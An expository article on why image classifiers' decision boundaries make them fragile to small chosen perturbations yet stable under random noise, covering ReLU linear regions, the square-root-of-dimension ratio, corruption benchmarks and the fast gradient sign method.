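# How the shape of learned decision rules explains adversarial examples and robustness to random noise

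## What is the shape of a decision rule, and what needs explaining?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a deliberately chosen way, so that the classifier gets it wrong. To a person, the changed picture usually looks the same as the original. Random changes seldom cause such errors, even when they are a good deal larger, and researchers have been trying to explain the difference since 2013. One family of explanations is geometric, attributing the difference to the position and shape of the borders between a trained classifier's classes.

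### Regions, borders and distances

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 by 28 pixels, so its list has 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If we treat each value as a coordinate, the image is a point in a space with 784 axes. We call this space the input space and write d for its number of axes.

A neural network turns an input x into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The scores vary continuously with the input. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the last step, picking the highest score, turns the network into a classifier. All the inputs that receive the same answer form a decision region. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier's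 whole role as dividing the input space into such regions.

The decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the scores of two classes are equal. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write it as the set of points where $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$, with $f_i$ the score of the correct class and $f_j$ the score of a wrong one. They count its curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the input, negative where it bows away, and zero where it is flat.

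The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that moves it to the boundary. This length depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes; the maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Adding 0.01 to every pixel of an MNIST digit is a change of length 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, because the image has 784 pixels and the square root of 784 is 28. Unless stated otherwise, distance means Euclidean distance.

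For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula. The winning class leads a rival by $w \cdot x + b$, where w is the gradient of the lead. It points in the direction in which the lead rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. A change δ to the input shifts the lead by $w \cdot \delta$. For a given length, δ reduces the lead most when it points directly against w, so the smallest change that erases a lead of size s has length s/‖w‖. Under the maximum norm, the most efficient change moves every coordinate by the same amount, with signs opposite to those of w's entries, and the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of those entries. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the formula for any norm.

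### The flat pieces of a ReLU network

A network with hidden layers is not linear as a whole, because each hidden layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, so at any given input each hidden unit is either off (outputting zero) or on (passing its sum through).

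This is enough to make the network piecewise linear. At an input x, some units are on and the rest are off. This pattern stays the same near x, so the units that are off contribute nothing and the others pass their sums along unchanged. Each ReLU step near x is therefore multiplication by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Croce and colleagues write out the whole network this way, alternating weights and zero-one matrices up to the output. A chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step, so the scores near x are $Vx + a$ for some matrix V and vector a.

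The formula holds until a unit switches. While the pattern stays the same, each unit's sum is a linear function of the input, so the inputs that keep the sum's sign lie on one side of a flat surface. In a network with N hidden units, the inputs that share x's pattern therefore form the overlap of N half-spaces, which is a convex region with flat sides. The linear piece around x is at least this large, and it can be larger because neighbouring patterns sometimes give the same formula, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) makes explicit. The same construction works for other piecewise-linear units, and *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) extends it to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

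Within one piece, the difference between two classes' scores is linear, so the boundary between them is flat. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary changes direction only where it meets a surface on which a unit in an earlier layer switches on or off. This can happen in many places, since the maximum possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers, by a theorem in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). A trained network may have far fewer pieces than this maximum.

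A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$$

Let f be the score of class A minus the score of class B. The classifier chooses A where f is positive and B where f is negative. The two axes divide the plane into four pieces.

| Piece | Formula for f | Gradient | Boundary on the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
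| Both coordinates positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1, 1) | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| Only x₁ positive | x₁ − 1 | (1, 0) | Ray running down from (1, 0) |
| Only x₂ positive | x₂ − 1 | (0, 1) | Ray running left from (0, 1) |
| Both coordinates negative | −1 | (0, 0) | None |

The boundary consists of two rays joined by a slanting segment. At the point (0.4, 0.4), the lead is −0.2 and the gradient has length √2, so the boundary is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 away, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). In the maximum norm, the distance is 0.1. These values are exact because the boundary is nearer than the edge of the piece, which is 0.4 away. Croce and colleagues prove that the linear formula is exact under this condition.

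The formula fails at (−1, −1) because the gradient there is zero. The local formula is a constant −1, so it contains no boundary. The edge of the piece is 1 away, which guarantees only that the boundary is at least that far. The actual distance to the boundary is 2, reached at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In the maximum norm, the distance is 1.5.

The example's boundary is also flat except at two corners, where it turns by 45 degrees at once and curvature in the ordinary sense is undefined. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues address this problem by approximating a ReLU network with a smooth function, whose curvature is defined, on a scale coarser than the network's linear pieces. Paiton and colleagues leave networks with non-smooth units such as ReLU to future work.

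The boundary distance is hard to compute exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers instead look for upper and lower bounds on the distance. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change below some size can succeed gives a lower bound. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within a stated size limit, so its reliability also depends on the quality of the attack.

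### The discovery of 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a common assumption in the field, that a network which recognises new images well also gives the same answer for images very close to them. They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choosing while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Because the exact problem is hard, they approximated it by using a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the length of the change and the network's loss for the chosen class, which shrinks as the network's output moves towards that class. They then searched for a weighting at which the network's answer changed to that class. Paiton and colleagues also credit Battista Biggio and his co-authors, who published on evasion attacks against machine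 learning the same year.

The method worked on every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, an image network with rectified layers, the root mean square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures. In the random sample of results they published, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Their comparison with random noise used smaller networks and MNIST digits. Two networks with test errors of about 1.6% fell to 0% accuracy on their training images under chosen changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel. These changes had a Euclidean length of less than 2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same networks, and noise of 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%. Noise of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still right.

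A second experiment allows a comparison of random noise and chosen changes of about the same size on test images. Three networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of unaltered digits. Random noise of 0.06 raised that to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while chosen changes of about 0.06 raised it to 100%. Some of the chosen changes also fooled a network trained on different images. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes in one network's adversarial examples to a distortion of 0.1, a network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of that size.

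These are small networks from 2013, and the exact numbers matter less now than the contrast. None of the networks in the MNIST comparison used ReLU units. The ones above used sigmoid units, which bend smoothly, and three others were linear classifiers with no hidden layer. A distortion of 0.062 fooled the most accurate linear classifier, and distortions of similar size fooled the deeper networks. So adversarial examples don't require flat pieces meeting at corners. If shape is the cause, the feature responsible must be one that ReLU networks share with smooth and linear classifiers.

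Szegedy and colleagues did not settle on an explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples sit in improbable "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. They also computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation steps. They acknowledged that such a loose bound allows small changes to have enormous effects but does not prove that they do.

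### Two facts, and three meanings of "robust"

Two facts need to be explained together. From almost any correctly classified input, a very short step in a well-chosen direction crosses the decision boundary, but a step of the same length in a random direction almost never does. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, described both facts in terms of distance. The robustness to random noise is how far one must travel along a randomly drawn direction, forwards or backwards, before the answer changes. The boundary distance is the shortest such distance over all directions. They derived a ratio between the two distances that grows with d, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and checked it on deep image classifiers. Paiton and colleagues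 found that the boundary is also close in two modern residual networks, which they examined around 100 test images.

"Robust on typical inputs" can mean several things, and a network can be robust in one sense but not in another. Describing networks as robust on typical inputs and fragile on adversarial ones is therefore ambiguous. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the definitions needed to distinguish these senses.

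The weakest reading is accuracy on unaltered test data, the probability that f(x) = y, where f(x) is now the classifier's answer and y is the true class. This accuracy doesn't measure how far the boundary is from the inputs the network classifies correctly.

Stability under random noise is the probability that f(x + v) = f(x) for a random change v. The answer f(x) need not be correct, so a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly stable. Stability also depends on the size of the noise. Szegedy and colleagues' networks were unaffected by noise of 0.1 and began to fail at 0.3.

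Robustness to everyday corruption is a network's average accuracy across the kinds of damage that pictures actually suffer. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test from 15 of them, including snow, fog, JPEG compression and four sorts of blur, each at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise is one of the 15, but most of the others don't move an image in a random direction. Blurring, for example, often moves an image a long way, and the distance and direction depend on the image, so theorems about random directions don't cover it. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in how much accuracy the networks lost to corruption, relative to AlexNet. A network can thus be accurate on clean images and stable under faint noise, and still do badly on a blurred photograph. The contrast with adversarial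 examples depends only on accuracy on clean images and stability under noise.

### What an explanation from shape has to deliver

In *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors wrote that early explanations of adversarial examples had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. They argued that the cause was linearity instead. Researchers have therefore used opposite shapes to explain the same fragility, which is a reason to be strict about what counts as an explanation.

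An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for how near the boundary is. As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues remark, how easily one can fool a classifier at a given input depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its shape. Shape alone does not determine that distance. In the two-input network, changing the constant from −1 to −10 leaves the four pieces, the gradients and the 45-degree corners unchanged, but increases the distance from (0.4, 0.4) to the boundary from 0.14 to about 6.5. Something about training or the data must therefore determine where the boundary lies.

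An explanation has to account for why random changes miss a boundary that is so close. The two-dimensional example is a poor guide here, because a step of length 0.2 from (0.4, 0.4) crosses the boundary in a quarter of all directions, so random noise of that size would cross it quite often. In 784 dimensions, random noise of the same size as the changes Szegedy and colleagues chose hardly ever crossed the boundary.

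An explanation also has to account for how easy the search is. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that methods that simply follow the gradient usually succeed in practice, even though a nearby boundary can be hard to locate according to worst-case theory. At (0.4, 0.4) the gradient points straight at the nearest stretch of boundary, whereas at (−1, −1) it is zero, so an attacker has no direction to follow.

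## Why does random noise rarely change the answer when a tiny chosen change does?

A decision boundary can pass very close to an input and still be hard to reach with random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly parallel to any given flat surface, so a random step moves the input mostly along the boundary and hardly at all towards it.

### The √d ratio for a flat boundary

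Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an input. The shortest way across is along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. If we move the input a distance L in a random direction, only the part of the move along the normal can bring it closer, because the rest is parallel to the boundary.

We can choose axes so that the first one points along the normal to the boundary. A direction is then a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. In a random direction, each square has the same average, 1/d, so the component along the normal is typically about 1/√d in size. A random step of length L therefore moves the input a distance of only about L/√d along the normal. If the boundary is a distance r away, L must reach about r√d before the step is likely to cross it.

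The chance of crossing follows from the same fact. When d is large, the component along the normal follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The step crosses if L times this component exceeds r, which happens with probability

$$P \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{L}\right)$$

where Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

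Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have three values per pixel, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at a distance r = 0.2 from the image. A chosen change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Random noise of length 2 is ten times as long, but it crosses the boundary only about once in 70 million tries. Noise of length 5 crosses about 1.3% of the time, and noise of length 11, roughly r√d, about 16% of the time. The chance never reaches one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

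In the two-input network, a step of length 0.2 crossed a boundary 0.14 away in a quarter of all directions. With 3,072 inputs, the chance that a random step of the same length crosses a boundary at the same distance is below one in 10³⁰⁰.

The ratio does not depend on r, so it cannot explain why r is small. Consider a classifier that separates all-black images from all-white ones at an average brightness of one half. For d = 3,072, the boundary is about 28 away from the black image, and the shortest change that reaches it turns the whole image mid-grey. A random step would have to be about 1,500 long to reach it. The ratio is still 55, but the grey image is not an adversarial example because the change is obvious. High dimension explains the gap between random and chosen changes, but not why a trained network's boundary is 0.2 away instead of 28.

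Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the ratio of the distance along random directions to the adversarial distance, r, to explain why adversarial changes are too small to see. That explanation works only if something else limits how much random noise a classifier can withstand. Without such a limit, r can be large and the distance along random directions even larger.

### Searching within a random subspace

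Semi-random noise, a term used by Fawzi and colleagues, falls between a purely random change and the worst possible one. The attacker can use any combination of m randomly chosen directions. If m = 1, the change is random except for its length and sign, and if m equals the input dimension d, the attacker can change the input in any direction.

For a linear classifier, the best the attacker can do is to follow the part of the normal that lies within the m-dimensional subspace. A random subspace captures about m/d of the normal's squared length, so this part has length about √(m/d), and the attacker must travel about √(d/m) times r. The first theorem of Fawzi and colleagues puts limits on the error. If r_S is the shortest successful change within the subspace, then

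$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r$$

with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)p, where K is the number of classes and p is a small number that one may choose. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and p but not on d. At p = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, so the estimate is tight. For a single random direction it is loose: the constants allow anything from about 0.3 to 33 times r√d. Some of that looseness is unavoidable, because a single direction can happen to run almost exactly parallel to the boundary.

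Because of the square root, an attacker who may use 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as the shortest one. In the colour-image example, an attacker limited to about 31 random directions out of 3,072 needs a change of length 2. Purely random noise of that length changes the answer once in 70 million tries.

A network's boundary can bend, and the second theorem states how much bending the result tolerates. Fawzi and colleagues measured bending by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the boundary's most sharply bent point. Their condition is

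$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d}$$

The factor m/d comes from how far the change moves parallel to the boundary. A semi-random change has a length of about r√(d/m), nearly all of it in that direction. Over a distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its flat tangent by about s²/2R, which here equals r²d/(2mR). This departure must be small compared with r, or the flat formula will misplace the boundary. When the condition holds, the flat result still applies with slightly wider limits, with the lower one multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, so sharp junctions where three classes meet do not violate it.

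For purely random noise, the condition requires a nearly flat boundary. With r = 0.2, d = 3,072 and m = 1, the radius of curvature would have to exceed 3,000 even if ζ₂ were 1, while the cube containing every possible image is only 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary that fails it may still show the √d ratio. The proof also assumes a smooth boundary, which a ReLU network does not have.

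Fawzi and colleagues tested the ratio on four trained networks. Two were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The other two, VGG-F and VGG-19, were larger networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 random images per network, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, first in the whole input space and then in a random subspace. They divided the subspace length by the whole-space length, then divided the result by √(d/m), so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. Results for single images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for MNIST in the smallest subspaces and 0.08 for VGG-19.

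That is close agreement for a theorem about nearly flat surfaces. But the smallest ImageNet subspaces still had about 1,500 dimensions, so these measurements do not test a single random direction. Both lengths also came from an approximate attack, and if it overestimated both by the same factor, their ratio would not change. Because κ is hard to compute in high dimension, Fawzi and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices instead. The bending in one set of slices met the condition for subspaces with as few as d/1000 dimensions.

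They also tried a non-random subspace. Its directions were shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one direction for every 228 dimensions of the input space. A combination of these words changed the network's answer, even though it was too faint to see in the altered photograph.

### Noise that favours some directions

Real noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Franceschi and colleagues analyzed this case using a slightly different measure of robustness. They measured the smallest noise level at which a fixed share of random samples, such as 1.5%, changes the answer.

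For Gaussian noise, a covariance matrix Σ records how strongly the noise varies in each direction. If Σ is scaled so that the variances add up to 1, and w is the gradient of a linear classifier, the ratio between this robustness and r is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert \sqrt{\Sigma}\, w \rVert}$$

When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the ratio is √d again. If the noise varies only in 30 directions, equally in each, and w lies entirely within them, the ratio drops to √30, or about 5.5, however large d is. If w lies entirely outside those directions, the noise never changes the answer. So random noise rarely changes the answer because it spreads over directions that the classifier ignores, and a large d only adds more such directions.

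Noise that alters every value independently, up to a fixed limit, gives a similar result when changes are measured in the maximum norm. The ratio is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries divided by w's Euclidean length. It is about 0.8√d if w points in a random direction and 1 if the classifier relies on a single pixel.

Franceschi and colleagues extended these results to nonlinear classifiers under a condition that suits ReLU networks better than the earlier one. The condition requires the boundary near an input to fit between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer the input than the closest boundary point and one slightly further away. The boundary can have corners as long as they stay between the planes.

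Their experiments also cover purely random noise, which the earlier measurements left out. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used the same constant to predict how much noise VGG-19 could tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs, and the predictions were close for every kind of uniform noise they tried. Coarse rounding of the colours behaves much like such noise, and most of the photographs kept their label when cut to as little as 3 bits.

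The assumption of a random w can start to fail when noise is confined to certain pixels. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet photographs and predicted a ratio between ½√d and 2√d. The prediction held approximately, but VGG-19 withstood more noise than the upper limit in photographs with many white pixels. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, which matters less to the network's answer. Noise confined to the pixels that show the object could change the answer more easily than predicted.

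### What random testing can miss

Anyone who checks a network by adding random noise to test images is sampling from the directions that hardly matter. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius L crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability

$$P \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{L^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

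For a fixed ratio of r to L, this limit shrinks exponentially as d grows. With the earlier values of r = 0.2, L = 2 and d = 3,072, the limit is one in ten million, which is above the estimate of one in 70 million, as an upper limit should be. By that estimate, a tester who tried 2,000 noisy copies of an image would have about a one in 35,000 chance of seeing an error.

Sutton and colleagues then built a model in which high accuracy, stability under noise and fragility under attack occur together. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the balls are a short distance 2g apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. The classifier can be accurate even though the balls overlap almost completely, because a random point in a ball with a large number of dimensions d lies only about 1/√d from its centre along any given line, including the line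 that joins the two centres. Once g is much larger than 1/√d, nearly every point falls on the correct side, about g from the boundary.

With d = 10,000, g = 0.05 and points spread evenly, the theorems guarantee that the classifier gets at most two points in a million wrong. A chosen change no longer than 0.1 produces a wrong answer for all but two in a million. Random noise from a ball of radius 0.5, five times as large, produces a wrong answer in at most 0.4% of cases. Because the boundary is flat, following the gradient finds the best direction for an attack at once.

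The model assumes that the data are not too concentrated anywhere in each ball. A more general version drops this assumption and allows the boundary to undulate around a plane, as long as the undulations have limited slope, but the quality of its limits then depends on how much is known about the data and the undulations. Both versions also require that the distance between typical points and the boundary does not shrink as d grows.

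Sutton and colleagues remove that distance by filling two half-balls with data and pushing them together along their flat faces, so that the boundary runs where the classes touch. Typical points then lie about 1/√d from the boundary, so r√d stays roughly constant however many dimensions there are. Noise of a fixed length now changes a roughly constant share of answers, and random testing finds the weakness. A small gap between the data and the boundary therefore hides fragility from random tests. The model takes this gap as given, since g is small because Sutton and colleagues chose to put the balls close together.

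They trained small convolutional networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs, and also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. Their attack followed the gradient in a straight line until the network's answer changed. Across several pairs of classes, it succeeded on a median of 90% of correctly classified test images for CIFAR-10 and 53% for Fashion-MNIST. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, drawn from balls with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack.

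At twice the attack's length, all 2,000 random changes failed on more than 99.6% of vulnerable test images in every collection of pairs. The table compares the results for larger noise with the flat-boundary formula's predictions, with r set to the attack's length.

| Images | d | Predicted at 5× | Measured at 5× | Predicted at 10× | Measured at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 784 | 0.002% | 13.4% | 99% | 57.4% |
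| Traffic sign pairs | 2,700 | near 0 | 5.1% | 0.02% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 3,072 | near 0 | 2.6% | 0.003% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | – | – | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | – | – | near 0 | 1.4% |

The measurements support the broad claim. Noise several times longer than a successful attack usually fails to change the answer, even in 2,000 attempts, and it fails most often on the ImageNet networks, which have by far the largest input space. However, most of the measured probabilities are far higher than the formula predicts.

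Part of the excess probably arises because the attack tried only one direction per image. Its length is therefore an upper bound on r, and the formula is very sensitive to r. If the boundary were 63% as far away as the attack suggested, the CIFAR-10 prediction at ten times the attack's length would rise from 0.003% to nearly 40%. A boundary that bends towards the input could also contribute. A flat boundary is close in only one direction, whereas Paiton and colleagues found adversarial changes too small to notice along dozens of perpendicular directions. Neither explanation fits Fashion-MNIST at ten times the attack's length, where noise succeeded less often than predicted. The boundary may bend away from many of those images, or strong noise may push most of them towards the same class, but the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

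The original MNIST experiments also show more errors than the flat formula predicts. The chosen changes show that the boundary is at most about 1.6 away on average. At that distance, the formula predicts fewer than one error in ten million for noise of 0.3 per pixel, but Szegedy and colleagues found an error rate of 5%. Some images lie much closer to the boundary than the average, and these probably account for some of the errors. So √d is a good guide to how much longer random noise must be than a chosen change to alter the answer, but the formula's tiny probabilities should not be used as failure rates for a real network.

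Sutton and colleagues also added random noise during training on CIFAR-10. Even strong noise made attacks only slightly less successful, and it lowered the networks' accuracy considerably. One would expect this from the geometry, since nearly all the noisy copies already lie on the correct side of the boundary, so training on them does little to move it.

### Blur, brightness and other everyday damage

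Everyday damage seldom moves an image in a random direction. Brightening, for example, always moves it in the same direction, by adding the same amount to every pixel value. For a 32-by-32 colour image, adding 0.1 to each value is a step of length 5.5, about as long as the noise that crossed the boundary 1.3% of the time. But the brightening direction's component along the normal need not be as small as 1/√d. If a network relies on overall brightness, that component can be large, and the answer may change almost every time.

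The damage therefore depends on the network and the task. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a network that identifies plant diseases was right on 99.57% of clean test images. Its accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points under Gaussian blur and by 43.2 points under brightening, averaged over five levels of severity. At the strongest brightening, it was right only 23.9% of the time. Additive noise did less harm than brightening but more than blur.

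The order is different for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses as a baseline. It was tested on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of damaged photographs.

| Type of damage | Accuracy at the mildest level | Accuracy at the strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8% | 65.5% |
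| Defocus blur | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 16.1% |

At the mildest level, blur does more harm than noise, so a model that withstands faint noise may not withstand blur. At the strongest level, noise does the most harm, which is consistent with the geometry because the formula allows frequent errors once the noise approaches r√d. The effect of noise also depends on its strength for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's accuracy from the third of the five levels. These results do not rank the kinds of damage fairly, because a blurred and a noisy photograph at the same level may differ from the original by different amounts.

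Newer networks do better on these tests, but this may be due more to their training data than to the shape of their boundaries. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) evaluated 58 vision models in *LAION-C* and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%. They point out that the huge image collections used to train recent models already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. When they tested the models on six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, average accuracy was much lower and varied far more between models.

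Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similarly wide spread among 36 models. They combined ImageNet-C with five other kinds of alteration, including geometric masks and artistic renderings, and measured how often an alteration made a correct answer wrong. The rate was 10.3% for the largest DINOv2, a model that learns from a curated collection of unlabelled images, and nearly 50% for ResNet-50. One of the five, called "random perturbations", shifts hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Only the amount of each shift is random, so √d offers no protection against it.

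## Does local linearity explain why tiny changes suffice?

A linear score with thousands of inputs can change a great deal when every input changes a little. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks behave almost linearly around each input, and that this alone is enough to produce adversarial examples. If they are right, linearity would explain why the boundary lies 0.2 away from an image instead of 28, which the √d ratio does not explain.

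### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier's score is $w \cdot x + b$, and an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. As before with the maximum norm, the most effective change moves every value by the full ε, here in the direction of its weight's sign. Nothing cancels, so the score shifts by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d$$

where m is the average absolute weight. In the maximum norm the change has size ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to d.

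In a linear classifier for 28-by-28 images whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the direction for each pixel is picked by coin toss instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. For 200-by-200 images with weights of the same size, the two shifts are 200 and about 1. Their ratio is √d, where d is the number of pixels, as in the earlier analysis of random directions.

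Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore not react to changes below that size, but a linear classifier does if enough of them shift its score in the same direction.

They then claimed that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen. Engineers design ReLU units and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear sums, to behave in very linear ways because such networks are easier to train. Sigmoid units are nonlinear, but engineers tune those networks so that the units mostly operate in the nearly straight middle part of their curve. This fits the early MNIST experiments, where sigmoid networks and plain linear classifiers were also fragile.

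### The one-step method

The argument also suggests a cheap attack. During training, a loss J measures how badly the network does on an input x with correct class y. An attacker can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, keep only the signs of its entries, and take one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation, which already computes gradients for training, gives the gradient with little computation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimisation for every image. The step is the most damaging change of its size for a two-class linear classifier, but for a network this is guaranteed only if the loss is linear over the whole step. The method's success rate is therefore a rough test of the local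 linearity explanation.

The original results are now of historical interest. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression model, which is linear, rose from 1.6% to 99% at telling 3s from 7s. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. For one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation equal to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

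A change of 0.25 to every MNIST pixel has a Euclidean length of 7, more than three times the length of the changes that Szegedy and colleagues found by optimisation, so it is not tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. But direction matters far more than length. Szegedy and colleagues' networks mostly withstood Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, which has a greater length of about 8.4.

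Goodfellow and colleagues also trained maxout networks on noisy images. The networks still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples when the training noise randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. These rates are about the same as the 89.4% without noise. Linearity explains this result and Sutton and colleagues' similar one on CIFAR-10, because a typical noisy copy of an image barely changes a linear score.

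The method's success is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. The step only has to lower the score far enough by its end, so the score can curve along the way, as long as the gradient at the start remains a fair guide to the slope further along.

### Ordinary scores grow as well

Whether a shift of 3.9 or 200 can change the classifier's decision depends on how large its lead was to begin with. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this their main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, the shift and the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ both grow in proportion to d. Their ratio stays the same, so a larger d does not make the classifier more fragile.

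Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s at two sizes, the original 28 by 28 pixels and an enlarged 200 by 200, with faint noise added to both. On each set they trained a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as it can from the training examples. Both classifiers made 2.7% errors. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took changes of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and about 31 for the large ones, which is 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The large images had more than fifty times as many dimensions, but the necessary change was no harder to see.

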